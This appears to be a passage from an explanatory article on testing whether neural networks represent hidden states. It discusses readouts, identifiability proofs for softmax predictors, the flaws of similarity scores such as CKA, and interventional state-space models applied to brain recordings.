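The researchers trained four variants for one pass through the data on a task in which an agent pushes a block. The variants differed in which extra outputs they had to predict during training, and the researchers discarded these outputs afterwards. The third column shows how closely the ranking of random plans by the model's distances matched their ranking by distances in the simulator, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

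| Extra training outputs | R² for the state | Rank correlation of plans | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.28 | 49% |
| The action between two successive observations | 0.89 | 0.42 | 64% |
| That action, the action toward a goal, and stand-ins for reward and value | 0.89 | 0.41 | 71% |
| That action and the action toward a goal | 0.90 | 0.41 | 93% |

Success nearly doubled while R² stayed almost the same. The rank correlation explains part of the difference in success, but not why three variants with similar correlations had success rates ranging from 64 to 93 per cent. Among the best plans, which determine what the agent does, the correlation was near zero for every variant.

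Readouts do detect severe failures. When Wang and colleagues removed the penalty that keeps the activations spread out, the readout's R² fell to about −6 and the success rate fell to 2 per cent.

The gap also depends heavily on the amount of training. After ten passes, the best variant succeeded 98.7 per cent of the time, only 2.7 points above the published result for LeWM. Wang and colleagues trained each variant only once, so chance differences between runs could explain some of the spread in the table.

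### What training for reward keeps

The state a network uses depends on what it is trained to do. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained recurrent networks to estimate how much reward each action would eventually bring in T-shaped mazes and a simulated mountain hike. The networks received only partial observations of these environments. The researchers knew each environment's rules, so they could calculate the belief state exactly or approximate it with a large set of simulated states.

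They then estimated the mutual information between the belief and the activations, which measures any kind of dependence, including nonlinear dependence. During training, this information rose for beliefs about variables that mattered for choosing actions and fell for beliefs about variables that didn't. Agents whose networks reached higher mutual information with the belief also earned more reward.

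This is a correlation, found without editing the activations, so it doesn't prove that the agents acted on the belief. It does show that the full belief state can be the wrong target for a network trained on reward. A next-observation predictor, by contrast, benefits from keeping any variable that improves its forecasts, even one that no later task will need.

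## What can be tested when the true state is unknown?

No one can measure the true state behind a page of text or a brain recording, so researchers cannot fit a readout to it. They can still check whether separately trained networks agree, and whether a network's activations leave out anything that would improve its forecasts. They can also disturb the system and see how well a model predicts the response. Of these tests, only disturbing the system can identify individual state variables, and only under strong assumptions.

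### Why equal forecasts give linearly related activations

Most next-token predictors end in a softmax. The network turns a context c into a vector of final activations h(c), stores an output vector g(y) for each token y, and gives y a probability proportional to exp(g(y) · h(c)). *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proved that if two such networks have the same width and make the same forecasts, an invertible linear map relates their final activations.

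The proof compares each token y with a fixed reference token r. The factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1 cancels, which leaves:

log [p(y given c) / p(r given c)] = (g(y) − g(r)) · h(c)

A second network, with activations h′ and output vectors g′, gives the same probabilities, so:

(g(y) − g(r)) · h(c) = (g′(y) − g′(r)) · h′(c)

Suppose each network has m final activations. Choose m tokens and make the differences g(y) − g(r) the rows of a matrix L, and do the same for L′. Then L h(c) = L′ h′(c), and if both matrices are invertible:

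h(c) = L⁻¹L′ h′(c)

The same matrix works for every context because L and L′ don't depend on c. The matrices can be invertible only if there are at least m + 1 tokens and their output vectors vary in every direction. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand final activations, so it has more than enough tokens.

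The theorem covers only the final activations, which need to encode only the next forecast. In the random-random-XOR process, for example, the last layer can discard information needed only to predict later bits. If two accurate predictors have similar final activations, the similarity therefore follows from their forecasts and is not additional evidence that either network tracks a state.

Roeder and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis to measure agreement between two networks. It finds the weighted sum of one network's activations and the weighted sum of the other's that correlate most strongly, then repeats the search for sums uncorrelated with those already found. The average of these correlations is 1 if the two sets of activations are linearly related. In a simulation that met the theorem's conditions, two networks learned to sort points into 18 classes, and the average correlation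 reached its maximum after about 4,000 training steps. On a harder task, matching patches from the top and bottom halves of photographs, agreement grew with training time, the amount of data and the number of hidden units.

The paper also compared four published sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The final activations agreed across models much more closely than those of three earlier layers. This fits the theorem, although the four models differ in width and don't make identical forecasts.

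### Networks of different widths

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) removed the equal-width and diversity requirements. A network's forecasts depend only on the table of products (g(y) − g(r)) · h(c) for all tokens y and contexts c. The rank of this table, which the paper calls the effective complexity, is the number of dimensions that contribute to the forecasts. Networks with the same forecasts have the same table and therefore the same effective complexity. As with the Hankel matrix of a linear system, two ways of factoring the table differ only by an invertible matrix, so the parts of their activations that contribute to the forecasts are linearly related.

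Two networks that make the same forecasts can differ in any part of their activations that doesn't affect those forecasts. Suppose the activations fill three dimensions but all the output vectors lie in a plane. The direction perpendicular to that plane never affects a forecast, so one network could use it to store the length of the text while another fills it with noise. A tester should therefore compare only the directions that affect the forecasts.

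The result also determines which linear readouts carry over between networks. For example, a linear readout from a network's activations after a text might reproduce the answer the network would give if a question such as "Is the text written in English?" were added. Under conditions that Marconato and colleagues specify, either all networks with the same forecasts have such a readout or none do, so finding it in a second one doesn't independently confirm the first finding.

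### Nearly equal forecasts

Separately trained networks almost never make exactly the same forecasts, and nearly equal forecasts guarantee much less than identical ones. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra loss from using one network's forecasts on data drawn from the other's. Suppose one network gives a picture probabilities of 0.998 for "cat", 0.0019 for "truck" and 0.0001 for "ship", and another network swaps the last two. The KL divergence is only 0.005, because both networks give "truck" and "ship" very low probabilities. But the log odds of "truck" against "ship" change from 2.9 to −2.9, and the linear map in the proof comes from log odds like these.

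*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) constructs an extreme case in which two networks make nearly identical predictions but no linear map relates their activations. In the first network, every label has an output vector of length ρ, and each input's activations lie closest to the vector of its most likely label. The second network rearranges the labels' directions and moves the activations along with them. Increasing ρ leaves the activations unchanged but makes both networks more certain of the same labels, so the KL divergence between their predictions approaches zero. Raising ρ from 3 to 18 cut the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between the two sets of activations never exceeded 0.001.

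They found a milder version in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Two training runs had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but an average canonical correlation of only 0.55. One network placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. However, the KL divergence between these networks was about 1.1, so their forecasts differed greatly. The experiment shows that networks with nearly equal loss can differ internally, but not that networks with nearly equal forecasts do so in practice. Each network also had to represent ten classes with two final activations, which is unusually few. In simulations with simpler classes, wider networks agreed more closely in both forecasts and activations.

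A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), uses a stricter measure of closeness. A logit is the product g(y) · h(c) that determines a token's probability, shifted here so that the logits for each context average zero. If d is the root mean squared distance between two networks' logit vectors, then:

average canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (mμ)

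Here μ is the smallest variance of the logits along any of their m directions. Close logits therefore guarantee similar activations, unless some direction barely affects the logits.

A small KL divergence also limits d, but the limit is usually too loose to help. If no probability falls below τ, then d² is at most the divergence times 4(log τ)²/τ. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million. In the Mess3 process, no letter ever has a probability below 0.11, and the factor is about 165 for networks whose forecasts also never fall below that minimum. Near-equal forecasts are therefore much better evidence of similar activations in a small noisy system than in a language model.

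Nielsen and colleagues tested the difference by training student networks to copy a teacher. On a simulated task, students trained on KL divergence matched the teacher's accuracy of 99.9 per cent, but their average canonical correlation with the teacher was only 0.58. Students trained on logits reached a correlation of 0.999. On synthetic bird pictures, a linear readout could recover attributes such as crest color from the teacher and, less accurately, from the students trained on logits. The readout did little better than guessing among the 33 attributes when applied to the students trained on KL divergence, even though these students named the birds well. The choice of loss may not explain the whole gap, because the students trained on logits also ended with the lower KL divergence on both tasks.

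### What networks can agree on without being right

Two networks can agree on a state that is wrong or incomplete. The linear map in the softmax proof exists whenever the forecasts are equal, even if they are inaccurate. Two networks that predict a cart's speedometer could have identical activations without representing the cart's position. Networks trained on the same data are also limited by the same gaps in that data. In the simulated environment with a hidden coefficient, for instance, all five recurrent models missed the coefficient, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem.

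Agreement between networks is stronger evidence when they had different sources of error, for instance because they learned from different sensors. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that as networks grow, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. The evidence for this hypothesis depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity between representations.

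### What similarity scores miss

The most common score is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced for this purpose in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Let the rows of X and Y be two networks' activations on the same inputs, with the mean of each unit subtracted. In its linear form:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The score is high if pairs of inputs that look alike to one network also look alike to the other. Rotating a network's representation or rescaling all of it equally doesn't change the score, but stretching one direction relative to the others does. Kornblith and colleagues wanted the score to be sensitive to such stretching for two reasons. A score that stays the same under every invertible linear map can't distinguish networks with at least as many units as test inputs. It also can't reflect which directions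 have the greatest variance, and these tend to be similar in networks trained from different starting weights.

This choice is a problem for hidden states because observations don't determine the relative scale of the state variables. In the examples below, s₁ and s₂ are independent state variables and q is an unrelated quantity, all with variance 1.

| First network | Second network | State variables in both | CKA | Average canonical correlation |
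|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10s₁ and s₂ | s₁ and 10s₂ | s₁ and s₂ | 0.02 | 1 |
| 10s₁ and s₂ | 10s₁ and q | s₁ only | 0.9999 | 0.5 |

CKA can be close to zero when two networks both hold the full state, and nearly perfect when one of them has lost half of it. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that the raw score has no useful lower limit even when two networks align exactly, because rescaling or duplicating features can reduce it. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise can also lower the score. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari et al., 2023) shows that the score can change considerably with little change in what the networks do.

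*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens in trained networks. One network learned to output both an easy, linear feature of its input and a hard, nonlinear one perfectly. The easy feature accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the hard one for about 5 per cent. By representational similarity analysis, another score based on pairs of inputs, this network closely resembled networks trained only on the easy feature and differed greatly from those trained only on the hard one. This is partly because networks tend to learn easy features first. Networks can also compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that are not linear transformations of one another, so two networks that both compute it may not have similar representations.

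Scores can also be high by chance. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) warns that ordinary CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated random data as the number of units grows relative to the number of inputs, as is common with brain scans. For two unrelated sets of 1,000 units with random activations on 1,000 inputs, the expected score is about 0.5. With 10,000 units in each set, it is about 0.9.

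Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that reporting only the best-matching pair of layers gives deeper networks a further advantage, because they have more pairs to choose from. To correct both problems, they shuffled which inputs go together, repeated the whole search for the best pair, and counted only similarity above what shuffling produced. This largely removed the apparent convergence of vision and language models in CKA and similar scores. The models still increasingly agreed on which inputs were each other's nearest neighbors, but not on how far apart those neighbors were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the two kinds of score differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast alone doesn't show that only local structure converges.

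Networks could share neighbors because they all represent the same state, each distorting it differently, or because they represent the same few prominent variables and differ on the rest.

### Disturbing the system

Experimenters can learn more by changing the hidden state directly. Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, fit a model of this form to recordings of a system that receives known pulses of stimulation, u(t):

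x(t+1) = k(t) ⊙ f(x(t)) + B u(t) + w(t)

y(t) = g(x(t)) + measurement noise

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors, and B determines which state variables each pulse reaches. The entries of k(t) are 0 for the variables a pulse reaches at that step and 1 for the others. A pulse replaces a variable's normal update, so the variable's next value does not depend on the past. Tolle and colleagues call this a hard intervention.

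Even without pulses, the model's assumptions determine the state up to an invertible linear map and a constant shift. The function g must give different noiseless observations for different states, and the noise w must be Gaussian with constant covariance. Suppose two models with states x and x̃ fit the same recordings. Compare the probability density of one next state after two different current states. Changing coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio. The logarithm of the ratio is a linear function of the next state plus a constant, in x for one model and in x̃ for the other. With enough pairs of current states, the map between x and x̃ must therefore be linear apart from a shift, much as enough tokens ensured linearity in the softmax proof.

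Pulses rule out most of the remaining linear maps. Suppose a model wrongly uses x₁ + x₂ as one of its variables, and a pulse reaches only x₁. The pulse changes the sum, so the model implies that the sum no longer depends on the past. But it still does through x₂, which contradicts the model. If for every pair of variables some pulse reaches exactly one of them, the data determine the variables up to order, scale and shift. If two variables always receive pulses together, the experiment can't separate them.

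Tolle and colleagues first tested the method on the FitzHugh–Nagumo equations, a simplified model of a nerve cell with two state variables. They gave the fitted models four nonlinear measurements and random pulses. A version with nonlinear dynamics recovered the cell's repeating cycle, while a linear version produced a spiral. They then simulated three theories of decision-making that can produce indistinguishable recordings. The nonlinear version recovered the right dynamics for all three. The linear version failed on the theory with two stable outcomes, merging them into one.

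In the two-outcome system, the accuracy of the recovered state rose from near chance without pulses to near its maximum with about 600. Varying the strength of the pulses helped more than varying their timing.

The method also predicted real recordings. In a macaque's prefrontal cortex, with 96 electrodes and 12 stimulation sites, the nonlinear version predicted more accurately than the linear one, and its advantage in rollouts was largest after stimulation. In one epilepsy patient, the correlation between predicted and measured responses for a stimulation site withheld from training was 0.71 with the nonlinear version and 0.37 with the linear one. That test had only ten trials, and the site was 3.5 millimeters from one used in training.

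The true state behind these recordings is unknown, so the scores are evidence of better forecasts but not of correct variables. The theorem also requires stimulation to override a neuron's normal activity completely. Electrical stimulation may not do this, though simulations suggest that the method tolerates some departure from the requirement. Text is harder still to test, because researchers can set a hidden variable in the process that produced a document only if they planted that variable themselves.

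### Signs that a state is sufficient

Tolle and colleagues' simulations also suggest that, when the true state is unknown, rollout accuracy is a better guide than reconstruction accuracy to whether a model has recovered it. Reconstruction accuracy, which measures how well a model reproduces observations it has already seen, stayed near its maximum even when the model had the wrong state, but rollout accuracy rose and fell with the accuracy of the recovered state. These rollouts included new pulses, so a model couldn't score well by continuing a familiar pattern.

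Another sign is that the forecast error stops falling as researchers widen the bottleneck through which the past can influence the forecast. This test correctly selected two dimensions on the FitzHugh–Nagumo data. The width at which the error levels off is an estimate of how many dimensions the forecasts need, which may be fewer than the system has, as with the cart's speedometer. That width can also be hard to find, as in the simulated nerve cell, where the error kept falling beyond the true number of gates. The test can't show what the dimensions represent, or detect a variable that improves the forecasts by less than the variation between training runs.

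Comparing runs with different random seeds helps to show whether a representation depends on the data and training method or on chance. If two runs forecast equally well but their bottlenecks differ by more than the allowed change of coordinates, at least some of what they hold is arbitrary. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because they can all be wrong in the same way. Wide untrained linear networks also generally agree with one another, because each preserves its whole input, so this test also needs untrained networks as a control.

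The most direct check is to give a second predictor the network's activations and see whether adding older observations improves its forecasts. If the activations contain everything useful about the past, the older observations can't help. In the one-variable linear system, for example, they would help if the network stored only the latest observation, but not if it stored the filter estimate.

Researchers should run this check several steps ahead. In the process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit, a network that stored only its forecast of the next digit would pass one step ahead but fail two steps ahead. Finding no improvement is weaker evidence than finding an improvement, because the second predictor may be too simple, or have too little data, to use information the activations lack.

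A network that copies its whole history into its activations passes this check at every horizon without computing any state. A narrow bottleneck makes this copying harder. If older observations don't improve the forecasts of the network with the narrowest bottleneck that still forecasts well, that bottleneck probably holds a minimal state for the data, though its coordinates are unknown.
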